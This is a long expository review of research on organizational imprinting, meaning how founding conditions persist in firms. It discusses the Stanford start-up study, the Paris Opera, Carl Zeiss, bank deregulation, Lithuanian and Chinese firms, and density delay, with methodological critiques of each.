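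Hannan and colleagues also expected a change of blueprint to delay a stock exchange listing, but it did not. However, among the 42 firms that went public after joining the sample, market value grew about 5 percent a month more slowly in those that had changed the blueprint and not brought in an outsider. Hannan and colleagues compound this over three years to get a gap of almost six to one between two otherwise identical companies. Their calculation assumes that each month's gap carries over in full to the next, but they estimate that 98 percent of it does (measured in logarithms), which reduces the three-year gap to about 3.6 to one. Even that is a very large effect to infer from 42 technology stocks in the years around the dot-com crash, and the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

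The founding model had effects of its own. None of the 11 firms founded on the commitment model failed, and they went public at more than three times the rate of engineering firms. The absence of failures has attracted more attention than it deserves. With an overall failure rate of 18 percent, a group of 11 firms would have no failures by chance about one time in nine.

Changing the blueprint harms a start-up much as structural inertia theory predicts, but that harm is not in itself evidence of imprinting. It can even create a selection effect that makes blueprints look more persistent than they are, because a later survey would miss many of the firms that changed and then failed.

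### Which came first, the change or the trouble?

A company that is doing well has little reason to change its terms of employment. One that is running out of money may drop its family atmosphere, impose strict controls and fail anyway, in which case the change was a symptom of its financial trouble. Hannan himself lent this objection some support when he told Stanford GSB that companies often change how they manage employees to cut costs.

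The researchers measured blueprints when they sampled the firms and counted only later failures, so failure itself cannot have caused the change in blueprint. But a slow decline that began before the interviews could have caused both the change and the failure.

To deal with that possibility, Hannan and colleagues controlled for revenue, venture capital funding, industry and the state of the stock market. Revenue, which should be the most useful of these controls, is a poor measure of distress here. The researchers could find no revenue figure for 32 percent of the monthly records and entered zero for them. They also used the level of revenue, although a firm in trouble is one whose revenue is falling or whose costs exceed it. To their surprise, revenue had no detectable effect on failure in their analysis, so controlling for it can hardly have removed the influence of financial trouble.

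They offer further evidence that trouble was not the cause. Of the factors they measured, only revenue, age and industry predicted which firms would change their blueprint. In earlier work on a subset of the firms, blueprint changes tended to accompany layoffs and financial or legal turmoil, but controlling for those events did not weaken the link between blueprint change and staff turnover. This is their most direct evidence, though it concerns turnover rather than failure.

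They also use evidence from the stock market. If a changed blueprint were merely a sign of a bad company, investors should have noticed and paid less for its shares at the start. But firms that had changed their blueprints were not valued lower on their first day of trading, and the gap appeared only afterwards. This evidence covers only firms healthy enough to go public, while the objection is about less healthy ones.

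The result for outside chief executives gives some further support. Boards of struggling companies often bring in an outsider, so if trouble explained everything, firms with an outsider should have failed more often even when they kept their blueprint. They did not, but there were only 18 such firms, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a threefold increase there as well.

On balance, the controls make it less likely that trouble explains the whole effect, but it could still explain a good part. The problem is worse for the turnover results, because the researchers could not date the changes of blueprint, and some may have been attempts to stop people leaving. The project lacked a month-by-month record of each firm's cash and of when its employment terms changed. With that record, one could compare firms in equally bad shape that did and did not change.

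### Ventures that revise their designs

Some new ventures revise their organizational designs despite the costs of change. Oliver Alexy, Katharina Poetz, Phanish Puranam and Markus Reitzig examined such ventures in *Adaptation or Persistence?* (2021), and their evidence counts against the idea that a young firm is stuck with its first design. The Stanford figures point the same way, since nearly half of the firms in the 2006 paper had changed at least one element of the founder's blueprint.

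The two bodies of work need not conflict, because a firm's design is different from its blueprint. Ruth could split her engineers into two teams, merge them again a year later and appoint a head of operations, all while hiring for skills and trusting colleagues to keep each other working. Under the Stanford coding, her blueprint would be unchanged. Hannan and colleagues expect little damage when a firm changes its products, owners or production methods, but serious disruption when it changes what its employees thought they had agreed to.

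The Stanford method could also miss revisions of the blueprint. It compares two points, the founding and the interview, so a firm that tried formal controls for a year and then went back to its old ways would count as stable. Answering Alexy and colleagues' question of how a design comes to be revised requires observations from the years in between. In a young firm, a blueprint may sometimes persist because the founder tried alternatives and returned to it, rather than because the founder was never able to leave it.

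## The Paris Opera and Carl Zeiss: how a founder's choices are built in

The Stanford researchers compared founders' plans with their firms some years later, but they did not observe how the plans became part of the firms. Two historical studies use documents to trace that process. The sociologist Victoria Johnson studied the founding of the Paris Opera in a 2007 article and in her book *Backstage at the Revolution* (2008). Markus Becker used the archives of Carl Zeiss, the German maker of optical instruments, for *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* (2025).

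### An academy that sold tickets

The poet Pierre Perrin rejected the common opinion that French was a poor language for singing. In 1659 he and the composer Robert Cambert put on the *Pastorale d'Issy*, which, according to the Paris Opera, was the first sung French play on a French stage. In 1666 he proposed to Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, that the king create an academy of poetry and music to develop a new kind of sung drama.

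Perrin had two types of organization to draw on. One was the royal academy, a body of experts to whom the crown gave authority over an art or science. The dance academy that Louis had set up in 1661, for example, codified dances and examined dancing teachers. The other was the public theatre, which sold tickets to anyone and relied largely on the proceeds.

Perrin's first plan was for something closer to an academy, whose members would discuss French opera. By 28 June 1669, when Louis signed the letters granting him his privilege, the plan was for a performing company. According to the letters, which the Paris Opera has published in English, Perrin told the king that the Italians had academies whose members, some of them nobles, sang operas in public, and that the people who funded the performances recovered their money by charging admission. The Italian precedent probably made the scheme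 easier to approve. The historian Brian Vick (2009), in a review also titled *Backstage at the Revolution*, nevertheless calls the mixture of academy and theatre unique.

Perrin took the royal charter, the title, the aim of perfecting an art and the exclusive authority over it from the academies. He took public performance, ticket sales and private funding from the theatres, and even officers of the king's household had to pay to get in.

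Johnson argues that founders select from their environment, so the environment alone does not determine the imprint. Paris had both academies and theatres in 1669, and nothing required an opera company to combine features of both. As Becker recounts, Johnson's 2007 article explained imprinting through the founder's dealings with the people whose support he needed. Those dealings also limited Perrin's choice. He could not proceed without the king's signature, and the move from discussing opera to performing it may have been the court's idea as much as his.

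### What the privilege fixed

The historian Solveig Serre quotes the main terms of the privilege in *Monopole de l’art, art du monopole ?* (2008). For twelve years, nobody could stage opera in French verse in the kingdom without Perrin's consent. Offenders faced a fine of 10,000 livres and the loss of their theatre, machines and costumes. Perrin would receive a third of the proceeds, which gave him a reason to look for offenders. Nobles could also sing at the Opera without losing their rank, whereas the Church excommunicated actors at other theatres.

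The king gave Perrin no regular subsidy, so whoever held the privilege had to cover any losses. According to the Paris Opera, Perrin opened with *Pomone* in March 1671, went to prison for debt, and gave up the privilege to the court composer Jean-Baptiste Lully in March 1672. He was gone within three years of the grant, so his presence cannot explain why the form lasted.

Lully kept the monopoly and extended it. By 1675 the acting companies of Paris could use only two of their own actors as singers. Later kings restated the monopoly in nearly the same words in 1769 and 1784. But this century of continuity is not yet good evidence of imprinting, because successive kings still protected the Opera and chose to renew its monopoly.

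Directors meanwhile turned Perrin's protection against competitors into a source of income from them. Enforcement was weak. In 1716 the royal council fined the Comédie-Française, the main company for spoken drama, 1,000 livres for adding singers and dancers to plays by Molière, but in 1718 it let the company off. Directors found it more profitable to sell permission. In 1779 the Comédie-Italienne, a rival theatre, agreed to pay the Opera 30,000 livres a year for five years and 40,000 a year for the next twenty-five. From 1786 the fairground theatres alone paid about 120,000 livres a year, which Serre puts at a little over 12 percent of the Opera's total receipts.

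De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, describe a similar change in a modern social venture. The initial imprint persisted, but its function and form changed over time. A researcher who checked only whether the Opera still had its monopoly in 1780 would have found complete persistence and missed this kind of change.

### Through the Revolution

On 14 July 1789 a crowd on its way to the Bastille broke into the Opera to look for weapons. A decree of January 1791 was a larger threat to the Opera. It ended the Opera's monopoly by allowing any citizen to open a theatre and stage works of every kind after notifying the municipality. According to Vick, the revolutionaries moved the Opera back and forth between municipal and private control, but also gave it special subsidies. The historian Jeffrey Ravel notes in his *Review of Backstage at the Revolution*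 that under Napoleon it became the Académie impériale de musique and regained most of its pre-1789 privileges.

Johnson attributes this survival to the Opera's founding, which gave it an identity as a uniquely privileged part of French culture. A century later, officials who were abolishing privilege still could not imagine Paris without the Opera, or the Opera without its lavish sets.

Her evidence supports a fairly narrow imprint. The legal monopoly, the most concrete thing Perrin obtained, ended with the regime that had granted it. The repertoire had already changed. Serious operas had shrunk from five acts to three by the 1780s, and comic works had been introduced as "lyric comedies". The Opera remained a public opera company with a special claim on the state and a reputation for splendour. Even the splendour may owe more to Lully than to Perrin, who had little time or money to establish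 it.

Vick suggests another explanation. The revolutionaries readily turned monuments of royal glory into national ones, as they did with the Louvre, and the Opera may have benefited from the same thinking. If so, it might have survived regardless of what its founder had combined in 1669. The dance academy of 1661 is some evidence for Johnson's explanation, because it had the same royal patron but no theatre and disappeared with the monarchy, but one comparison cannot settle the question. The Opera also still attracted wealthy visitors from abroad, so even a government indifferent to its history had a practical reason to fund it.

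### Practices carried from a former employer

Perrin borrowed from institutions he could observe, whereas many founders today borrow from a previous employer. Researchers can measure how much they borrow by comparing the start-up with that employer, known as the "parent" firm.

In *Falling Not Far from the Tree*, Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein (2019) used survey and register data to compare start-ups with their parent firms and with other established firms. A start-up's organizational practices overlapped almost 10 percent more with its parent's than with those of other firms. If a start-up shared 20 practices with an ordinary firm, for example, it would share about 22 with its parent. About 70 percent of the comparisons with other firms showed less similarity than the average start-up had with its parent, whereas roughly half would if parentage made no difference. The parent's influence is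 therefore detectable but accounts for only a small part of what a start-up does.

Founders also chose which practices to copy. They were most likely to copy those that were valuable to a start-up, fitted its needs, were clearly defined and had effects that were easy to trace. This is quantitative evidence for Johnson's argument about selection. People choose their employers, however, which weakens the comparison in a way that is hard to correct. Someone who likes informal companies may join one and later found another without having learned informality from the first.

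*Cultural Spawning* (Ahn and Greve, 2025) extends the idea from practices to culture. Ahn and Greve argue that founders bring elements of the parent's culture into the new firm, to a degree that depends on the founder and on that culture. This would help explain why company cultures remain different even though firms can learn from one another. The claim is harder to establish than the one about practices, because a shared attitude to risk is harder to recognize in two firms than a shared rule about overtime. And if clearly defined practices transfer best, founders may leave much of the parent's culture behind.

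### How Zeiss and Abbe passed on their methods

Carl Zeiss opened his workshop in Jena in 1846. At the time, microscope makers designed lenses by trial and error, a method Zeiss admitted in an 1855 letter that he strongly disliked. He had already asked a mathematician to work out a theory of lens design, but the man died in 1854 without succeeding. The physicist Ernst Abbe joined the firm in 1866, and by 1872 he had a theory that let him calculate a lens's design before anyone made it.

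Becker finds that the two men shared two blueprints, one for high-precision manufacturing and one for developing products by scientific calculation. Unlike the Stanford founders' blueprints, which concerned employment, these were ideas about how to do particular tasks. Neither man had a model for how to structure a company, but they still shaped the firm's structure because it grew from fewer than 40 employees to more than 350 between 1872 and 1889, and the work had to be divided.

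Until then each craftsman had made a complete instrument. Zeiss and Abbe separated design from manufacturing, and within design Abbe separated calculation from technical drawing. He then grouped the specialists into offices. Later managers kept adding offices along the same lines, and the firm had two calculation offices in 1899, three in 1919 and five by 1943. Alexy and colleagues saw something similar in the eight young ventures they followed, where specific designs changed often but the founders' underlying logic of organizing changed less.

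Abbe and Zeiss taught employees habits that an office plan could not pass on. Abbe questioned a new manager, Max Fischer, for two hours a day for two years about every task and letter, and stopped only when he was sure that Fischer would act as Abbe himself would. Zeiss taught precision more harshly. Around 1885 he inspected some microscope stands, took the man who had made them to the anvil and smashed the stands with a hammer. The man left the firm. Becker treats this as evidence about the skills Zeiss required, but it also suggests a selection effect, since standards can last partly because people who don't meet them leave.

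Abbe was also a role model. He worked on calculation, production, strategy and sales at once, and his successors defined their own jobs just as broadly. Between 1919 and 1940, members of the management board took part in 27 percent of the firm's patents.

Finally, Abbe wrote rules for the firm. In 1891 he transferred it to a foundation, and in the foundation's 122-paragraph statutes he required at least one board member to be a scientific expert. He also barred the firm from industries without a close link between science and technology. By his own account, he was mostly writing down what the firm already did.

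| Mechanism | What it marked | How long the mark lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Early decisions | Job roles, offices, hiring and product range | Both successor firms set up calculation and development offices after 1945 |
| Teaching | Working practices in design and manufacturing | Both firms continued science-based design after 1945 |
| Role modelling | Breadth of managers' jobs | Until the mid-1960s in the West German firm |
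| Formal rules | Board membership, working practices and product range | A revised version of the statutes is still in force |

### Two firms after 1945

The division of Germany created a natural experiment by splitting Zeiss in two. Before the US Army handed Jena over to Soviet forces in 1945, it moved 77 of the most important Zeiss staff west, where they started a second firm. The company's patent documents and technical drawings had disappeared. For the next 45 years, one firm operated in a market economy and the other in a planned one.

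Four decades after the split, the two firms still patented in much the same fields. Becker cites a study in which Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander found a correlation of 0.93 between the firms' patents across technology classes. Formal rules cannot be the whole reason, because the East German authorities took over the Jena firm in 1948 and suspended the statutes there, yet the firm kept a scientist in top management until its last years.

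The correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both firms made optical instruments and any two optics companies will patent heavily in optics. Comparing Zeiss with an unrelated optical firm would show how much of the resemblance needs a historical explanation, and that correlation could be nearly as high. The 77 people who built the western firm had also learned their work in Jena, which could explain the resemblance in the early years, though hardly in the 1980s.

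Efficiency, the first of Stinchcombe's reasons for persistence, is also hard to rule out. A company that makes microscopes needs people who can calculate lenses, whoever founded it. Features that other firms lacked are better evidence of imprinting. Between the wars many companies had central research departments, while Zeiss left much of its research to the heads of its product departments. The West German firm had some central units, but these heads remained responsible for everything from research to sales until 1966. The East German firm, with the same history, set up central departments for research and development in March 1946. This difference suggests that Abbe's way of organizing research was a tendency that managers could override when they had reason to.

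### Founding stories and hindsight

Becker chose Zeiss partly because it was already known for features that had persisted. This is a sensible way to study how persistence works, but it cannot show how common persistence is. Other founders may have taught just as strictly and written equally detailed statutes, yet had successors who ignored both. A study that chooses companies for their persistence would leave those cases out.

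One could also object that Becker identified a sensitive period in retrospect. Abbe arrived twenty years after the founding, so Becker needs a second sensitive period to fit him into the theory. Becker chooses the change from craft to science-based design, which he calls a discontinuity. But Abbe brought about that change himself, so the main evidence that the firm was open to his influence is the influence itself. The firm's small size in 1872 is better evidence, because an observer could have noted it at the time without knowing what Abbe would do.

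A surviving company also tends to acquire a tidy founding story. Much of what Becker reports about Carl Zeiss's early devotion to precision comes from Abbe's writings of 1887 and 1896 and from a 1930 book by Abbe's former assistant. The story of the hammer appears in a 1952 history of the firm, written more than sixty years after the event. These writers knew which of the founder's habits had made the company famous, and may have remembered those best.

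Later managers invoked the founders for their own purposes. In 1903 Abbe's successor told the workers that they were obliged to act as Abbe had written, whether they liked it or not. *Enrolling Deceased Founders in Times of Change or Discontinuity* (2025) cites several studies of how people use founder figures to promote organizational change. A manager who cites Abbe may be following him or may be using his authority to support a decision already made, and meeting minutes will look the same either way. *Historicizing Imprinting* argues for greater use of historical methods in entrepreneurship research, with attention to how founders interpreted their situation and how others resisted them. At Zeiss that would mean looking for managers who wanted to drop Abbe's methods and finding out why they lost.

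Archives are useful for establishing the order of events. Zeiss's letter of 1855 shows that he wanted an alternative to trial and error before he met Abbe, and the price list of 1872 shows that the firm was advertising Abbe's calculations by then. Archives can also show who made a decision and what alternatives they discussed, but not what the firm would have become without Abbe, and they contain little of the skill that workers learned by hand.

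It also contains only what somebody kept. Becker consulted several hundred internal documents, but Zeiss employees had written them and chosen which to preserve. The Opera's records are much worse. Serre explains that departing directors treated its papers as their own property and could take them away, and fires destroyed its theatre in 1763 and again in 1781. Failed companies usually leave even fewer records. To learn how often a founder's choices last, a researcher would have to start from a list made at the time, such as a register of optical workshops in the German states in 1846, and follow every organization on it, including those that closed.

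## When technology, law or regime changed: city networks, banks and firms after socialism

The histories of Zeiss and the Paris Opera each follow one founding. A change in technology, law or political regime affects thousands of organizations at once, so researchers can compare those that started under different conditions but now operate under the same ones. They have done this with American company boards after air travel spread, American banks after limits on interstate business ended, and firms and entrepreneurs after central planning ended.

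### Company boards in old and new cities

In *The Pressure of the Past* (2003), Marquis examined the links that form when one person sits on the boards of two companies. He compared American cities whose business communities grew up before air travel with those whose communities grew up after it. Before air travel, a director from a distant city might have needed days to get to a meeting and back, so it made sense to choose directors who lived nearby. Marquis found that companies in the older cities still had more local networks long after flying had become routine. Today's travel technology can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both groups of cities.

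The size of a city complicates any such comparison. Suppose a country has 1,001 large companies, with 101 in one city and 11 in another. If companies formed links at random, a company in the larger city would have, on average, 10 percent of its links with local companies, and a company in the smaller city would have 1 percent. If the real figure were 20 percent in both, the larger city would be at twice the level expected by chance and the smaller one at twenty times. A city's age is probably related to the number of companies based there, so a researcher who ignored size could mistake its effect for the effect of history.

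Marquis argued that newer firms copied the local pattern. The imprint therefore belongs to a city's business community more than to any single company. Someone who started a company in Cleveland in 1980 could have flown in directors from anywhere, but local bankers and lawyers would have recommended people they knew, and established companies nearby would have had local boards. Stinchcombe's old industries kept their form through similar imitation, though their newcomers copied firms in the same industry rather than the same city.

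Comparing these newer firms with each other is also the most informative comparison, because two companies founded in 1980, one in an old city and one in a new city, are the same age and had the same flights available from the start. If the one in the old city has more local links, the difference can't be due to its age or to the travel technology available when it was founded.

The difference could still come from other features of old cities today. They may have more clubs, charities and universities where local executives meet, and more experienced directors within driving distance, so a company might choose a local board for convenience rather than custom. Two executives who meet on one board may also invite each other onto others, in which case the lack of air travel started the pattern and path dependence kept it going. Companies that move their headquarters from an old city to a new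 one could help to separate these explanations. If such a company keeps choosing directors from a single place, it is carrying the habit with it, but if its board soon looks like its new neighbours' boards, the surroundings matter more.

### Banks that had learned to run branches

Researchers can read a bank's founding condition from state law. Before 1978 an American bank could do business only in its own state. Some states let banks open branches throughout the state, some allowed only a single office, and others fell in between. In *Acquisitions as exaptation* (2010), Marquis and Zhi Huang asked whether these old rules affected which banks bought others once banks could expand across state lines.

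The branching rules in force when a bank was founded still influenced its acquisitions after deregulation, according to a Hong Kong University of Science and Technology summary of research on about 25,000 banks that existed between 1978 and 2001. Banks founded in states with statewide branching were more than 43 percent more likely than others to acquire banks once the rules changed. This is a relative figure, so if 2 in 100 of the other banks made an acquisition in a given year, just under 3 in 100 banks from branching states would.

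Marquis and Huang attribute the difference to what a bank must learn to run branches. Bank of America, based in San Francisco, opened an early set of branches in Los Angeles, too far away for head office to watch. It set up a network of auditors, regular reports, common procedures for collecting debts, and a system for routing and sorting cheques. A bank with one office needs little of this. After deregulation, buying a bank in another state posed much the same problem as opening a distant branch, so banks that had already solved it were better prepared.

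This is called exaptation, a term from biology for when a feature that developed for one purpose in one environment acquires another purpose in a later one. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept animals warm before any used them to fly. The banks developed the ability to manage branches and later used it to absorb acquisitions.

Exaptation distinguishes an imprint's origin from its current value. Current usefulness may be the only reason an organization keeps a feature, but it can't explain which banks knew how to run distant offices in the 1980s. A bank from a single-office state would have gained just as much from this skill, but its home state's law had never given it a reason to learn. Other banks had learned it because of the founding rules in their home states, and they used it to buy banks when the new market gave them a reason to.

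An imprint can also lose its value. Warren Boeker described American semiconductor firms founded in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Department of Defense was the main buyer and paid suppliers their costs plus a profit. These firms concentrated on research. Later, the main buyers were commercial customers who wanted low prices, which favoured younger firms that had concentrated on efficient manufacturing. In both industries the founding capability lasted, but whether it was an advantage depended on a change outside the firm.

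Exaptation makes imprinting harder to disprove. If an imprint can appear in a later period as a completely different behaviour, a researcher can connect almost any behaviour to almost any founding condition by proposing a hidden capability that links them. Marquis and Huang call the capabilities they study "deep and unobservable", and infer them from the law at a bank's founding and the bank's acquisitions decades later.

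Marquis and Huang do offer evidence about the step in between. Permission to open branches should have mattered less where branches were hard to build or unwelcome, and two further results fit this. Banks founded in states with poor roads and few cities made fewer acquisitions after 1978. So did banks founded in states whose political culture was hostile to large organizations, which they measured by farms per head, membership of the Grange (a farmers' movement) and votes for Progressive candidates who campaigned against big banks. But a state that was rural when a bank was founded is often still fairly rural, so these results may partly reflect the bank's current surroundings. A more direct test would be whether banks from branching states integrated their acquisitions faster or at lower cost.

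The main rival explanation is that banks from branching states were simply bigger. Cato Institute's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* attributes much of the efficiency gain from branching to selection, as better banks expanded at the expense of worse ones. It says the old restrictions had limited how large well-managed banks could grow. A good bank in a branching state could therefore have grown large before 1978, while an equally good bank in a single-office state stayed small. When interstate purchases became legal, the larger bank had more money to spend and would have bought more banks even if it had no special skill at running them. Marquis made this distinction in an earlier conference paper, *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*. He expected a bank's founding resources to lead to growth in general, and a history of coordinating separate units to make growth by acquisition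 more likely in particular. The test is whether banks of the same size and profitability still differ according to the law they were founded under.

Deregulation also has no single date. According to the Cato article, no state allowed out-of-state holding companies to buy its banks as recently as 1975, and the federal act that opened the whole country to branches and acquisitions took effect only in June 1997. Banks in different states therefore faced different rules for much of the period from 1978 to 2001, and those differences could account for some of the 43 percent. The years after 1997 are a better test of persistence because the legal differences had largely gone by then.

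### Lithuanian firms ten years after the plan

Central planning affected far more of a firm's work than a branching rule did. In 1985 the state set a Lithuanian factory's output and guaranteed that someone would buy it, so the factory did not choose its products or look for customers. Kriauciunas and Kale (2006), in *The Impact of Socialist Imprinting and Search on Resource Change*, asked how well such firms had adapted to a market economy. They surveyed 195 firms founded in 1986 or earlier, drawn from a business newspaper's lists of the country's largest, and 67 responded between November 2000 and May 2001. The smallest had 15 employees.

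The questionnaire covered six areas in which a firm might have changed its methods after 1990: quality control, training, wages, marketing, technology and products. Managers rated how much the first change in each area had helped with five goals, such as satisfying customers and improving the firm's competitive position. The ratings add up to a success score with a maximum of 25, and the average across 303 changes was 16.1.

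Kriauciunas and Kale distinguished two socialist imprints. A firm had a strong "market imprint" if managers said quality, productivity and costs had not been important reasons for a change. It had a strong "institutional imprint" if they said the law, the management structure, employees or unions had been important reasons. Firms with a stronger market imprint changed less successfully, and their success score was about 1.8 points lower for each additional point on the imprint's five-point scale. The institutional imprint made no detectable difference.

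The effect of the market imprint also depended on where a firm got its new knowledge. In about 18 percent of cases, the firm had contracted with a company from Western Europe or North America for help. In the rest, it had relied on its own staff or on help from a formerly socialist country. The published coefficients allow a separate estimate of the effect for each group.

| Imprint | Effect of one more point, with Western help | Effect of one more point, without it |
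|---|---|---|
| Market | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Institutional | −1.4 | 0.0 |

The market imprint thus mattered about two-thirds less in firms with Western help. But Western help seems to have made the institutional imprint more of a handicap, though this result is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Kriauciunas and Kale suggest that Western methods worked only where Lithuania had already changed enough to support them. Markets had opened quickly, while laws and expectations about work had changed slowly. A bonus scheme designed in Sweden might do little for a firm whose staff and union still expected equal pay.

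These numbers may not show how far an imprint can be weakened, because Kriauciunas and Kale's measure of the imprint has a serious problem. They had no information on what each firm was like under socialism, so they inferred its imprint from the reasons managers gave, in 2000 or 2001, for changes made after 1990. A manager who says that quality and costs were not reasons for a change is unlikely to report that the change did much for customers or competitiveness, so the negative relation would probably appear even in a country that had never been socialist.

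The treatment of blank answers may have added to it. Kriauciunas and Kale replaced each missing answer with a 1, the lowest rating, because interviews suggested that managers skipped items they thought unimportant. A skipped item therefore counted as failure on the success scale. It also counted as a strong socialist imprint on the market scale, which runs in reverse, assuming that they filled in the blanks before reversing it. A manager who hurriedly skipped items in both sections would then have made the firm look more socialist and less successful.

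The two imprint scores are also negatively correlated, at −0.46. If both imprints came from the same decades of planning, firms strongly marked by one might be expected to be strongly marked by the other. A simpler explanation is that some people rate every reason as important, which raises the institutional score and, because the market score is reversed, lowers the market score.

Kriauciunas and Kale acknowledge that a more direct measure, taken closer to the founding, would be better, and they recommend a comparison with firms founded after 1990. Without that comparison, even a perfect measure could not show that socialism had made these firms different from other Lithuanian firms. Shinkle and Kriauciunas (2012), in *The impact of current and founding institutions on strength of competitive aspirations*, came closer to the right design by examining firms' founding and current institutions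 together. They found that, as imprinting predicts, founding institutions limited how far Central European firms adapted to the new conditions.

Kriauciunas and Kale note that most employees and managers from the communist era stayed with their firms well into the 1990s, which may explain why the imprint lasted, if it is real. In that case the imprint should weaken as they retire, and a survey of the same firms in 2020 should find much less of it. Firms may also have had good reason to keep some of the old ways for a time. Kriauciunas and Kale cite research in which managers of Hungarian firms with Western partners thought it could be rational to follow socialist norms temporarily, although none believed that they could ignore the demands of a free market.

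### Party members in business in China

In China, the Communist Party had spread hostility to foreign capitalism, but it stayed in power and became the main source of the message that foreign business was now acceptable. Marquis and Kunyuan Qiao studied how this affected private entrepreneurs in *Waking from Mao’s Dream*, using data from 1993 to 2012. Their summary for LSE Business Review, *The paradox of communist entrepreneurs in China* (2018), estimates that 20 to 25 percent of China's roughly 27 million private entrepreneurs are communists, most of whom joined the party before starting their businesses.

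Marquis and Qiao found that a founder's communist imprint was associated with less effort to attract foreign capital and less expansion abroad. They describe the imprint as an information filter, meaning that the founder judges a foreign offer through beliefs formed earlier. If two entrepreneurs received the same proposal from a German investor, the one who had learned to see foreign capital as exploitation would be more likely to turn it down, even at a good price.

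The imprint had a weaker effect among founders who had direct contact with the government, for example through political councils or the industry networks that officials had set up. The government had not widely publicized its change of mind about foreign business, so entrepreneurs learned of it mainly by dealing with officials. The imprint was also weaker among entrepreneurs whose profits the government had expropriated, but probably for a different reason. Council members heard from a source they trusted that foreign partners were acceptable, whereas owners who had lost money to the state may simply have trusted it less, and so given less weight to the party's old teaching.

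Marquis and Qiao call this weakening "decay", but a difference between entrepreneurs with and without government contacts can also reflect who gets those contacts. Officials may prefer to appoint entrepreneurs who are already open to foreign trade. People who chose to join the party may also have already been more suspicious of foreigners. The first objection applies less to the result on expropriation, since officials are unlikely to have seized profits as a reward for openness. The best evidence would come from comparing the same entrepreneurs before and after they joined a council. Marquis and Qiao (2020) also published a ten-page correction to the paper, and the paper's estimates are best taken from there.

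China is a less complete test of persistence than Lithuania because the founding condition changed but did not disappear. Alisa Santikarn, reporting on a talk about Marquis and Qiao's later book *Mao and Markets*, recounts Marquis's argument that the West has failed to understand how closely state and market are intertwined in China. If so, a party member who avoids foreign partners may be acting on what he learned before 1978 or protecting himself in case the party changes its line again.

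### Fading, overwriting and layering

An imprint can weaken in several ways. It can fade, so that the founding condition has less effect over time, whether or not anything replaces it. It can be overwritten by a new imprint from a later sensitive period. It can also be layered, when the organization acquires a new imprint but keeps the old one, and both affect what it does.

A simple equation shows how to tell them apart. Let *Y* be the feature that interests the researcher, *F* the condition at founding, and *L* the condition in a later sensitive period:

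*Y* = *a* + *bF* + *cL*

Here *b* measures how strongly the founding condition still predicts the feature, and *c* measures how strongly the later condition does. If the imprint is fading, *b* gets smaller from one survey to the next. If the later period overwrote it, *b* falls to about zero soon after that period and *c* does not. If the two are layered, *b* and *c* both stay different from zero. A survey at a single date is enough to detect layering but not fading, because a small *b* may have been small all along.

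The Chinese entrepreneurs are the most likely case of an imprint fading. Marquis and Qiao claim only that dealings with officials made the entrepreneurs' old ideology matter less, not that a new one replaced it. The fading depended on experience as well as time, so a party member who rarely met an official might have kept his views for decades.

Socialism may have overwritten the capitalist imprint of some Lithuanian firms. Ten of the 67 firms that Kriauciunas and Kale studied dated from before 1940, when the country was still independent. The war generally interrupted the work of such firms, and the Soviet state then nationalized them. Kriauciunas and Kale assume that socialism "reimprinted" them, and once they controlled for their other measures, they found that these firms generally did not differ from the rest. That fits overwriting, but with only ten such firms, the study could easily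 have missed a moderate difference. These firms were also at least fifty years old when planning ended, so the influence of their capitalist origins might have faded anyway.

*Imprinting beyond the founding phase* (2020) examines layering in a social venture whose first imprint persisted but changed in form and function. It calls such imprints "sedimented", after the way a river lays new deposits over old ones. Suppose a founder starts a bakery to employ people who have been in prison, and at first hires nobody else. Some years later the bakery takes on investors and acquires budgets, sales targets and a professional manager. If it then hires whoever bakes best, the second imprint has overwritten the first. If it still recruits from prisons, but through a training scheme with a fixed budget, which it mentions on the packaging to sell more bread, the two imprints are layered, because the founder's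 commitment remains but has a new form and also serves as marketing.

Layering and exaptation can look alike because both give an old feature a new use, but in layering the organization also acquires a second imprint. The bakery's old commitment changed because the bakery had taken on something new. Bank of America found a new use for its auditors because the law changed, without a second imprint.

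Kriauciunas and Kale also imply layering when they argue that a firm combines new knowledge with what it already knows, so that even Western advice produces a mixture. They cite earlier research on joint ventures in which local managers changed their thinking in some areas of work and kept a socialist outlook in others. Kogut and Zander found a similar split at Zeiss, where the eastern and western firms had similar technology but dealt with customers very differently. Researchers who gave a whole firm a single score would miss these differences and could mistake a layered imprint for one that had partly faded.

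The difference between layering and overwriting matters most when conditions change again, because an imprint that lies under another may come back, whereas an overwritten one is gone. Lorenz's bittern, for example, raised broods with a female but turned back to his old keeper whenever the keeper appeared. An observer who had never seen the keeper visit would have concluded that the old preference had gone. A firm that has learned to compete on price might likewise return to equal pay and guaranteed jobs under a government that favours them. Researchers can find out only by observing the firm when the old conditions, or something like them, return.

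None of these cases provides a rate of decay. Kriauciunas and Kale assumed that a socialist imprint could last ten years and surveyed their firms only once, while Marquis and Qiao examined what weakens an imprint, not how fast it weakens. Measuring a rate requires at least two surveys with the same questions. If one point of imprint lowered success by 2.0 points in the first survey and by 1.0 point in a second survey ten years later, the effect would have shrunk by about 7 percent a year, assuming a steady rate. The researcher would also have to track firms that closed between the surveys, because the failure of the most strongly imprinted firms would also lower the average imprint among the survivors.

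## Firms founded in crowded markets and recessions

Official registers record when firms open and close, so researchers can follow every firm that started in a given year, including those that failed within months. They have used these records to study whether firms founded in a crowded market or a recession die sooner, or stay smaller, long after conditions have improved. Survival and size are cruder measures than work routines or the choice of directors, but they are available for very large numbers of firms. A lasting difference between firms founded in different years is called a cohort effect, and it may not be the result of imprinting.

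### The number of rivals at the start

This research began in organizational ecology, the study of how populations of organizations grow and decline. Ecologists noticed that very different industries have similar histories, in which the number of organizations rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off and falls. *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (Carroll, 1996) reports that the United States had almost 350 car makers around 1910 and fewer than 50 in 1945.

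Ecologists explain the rise by density, the number of organizations in the population. While a type of organization is new, each additional organization makes the type more familiar, so investors, suppliers and customers are more willing to deal with it and the death rate falls. Once everyone knows the type, an additional organization mainly adds competition, and the death rate rises. This explains growth up to a peak but not the steep decline that often follows.

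In 1989 Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan proposed that density at founding also has a lasting effect, which they called density delay. An organization that starts among many rivals may be unable to get enough capital or good staff, and so begin with poor routines that it never fixes. It may also end up in an unpromising part of the market and learn to serve customers that nobody else wants. Either way, it would be more likely to fail, even after the number of rivals had fallen.

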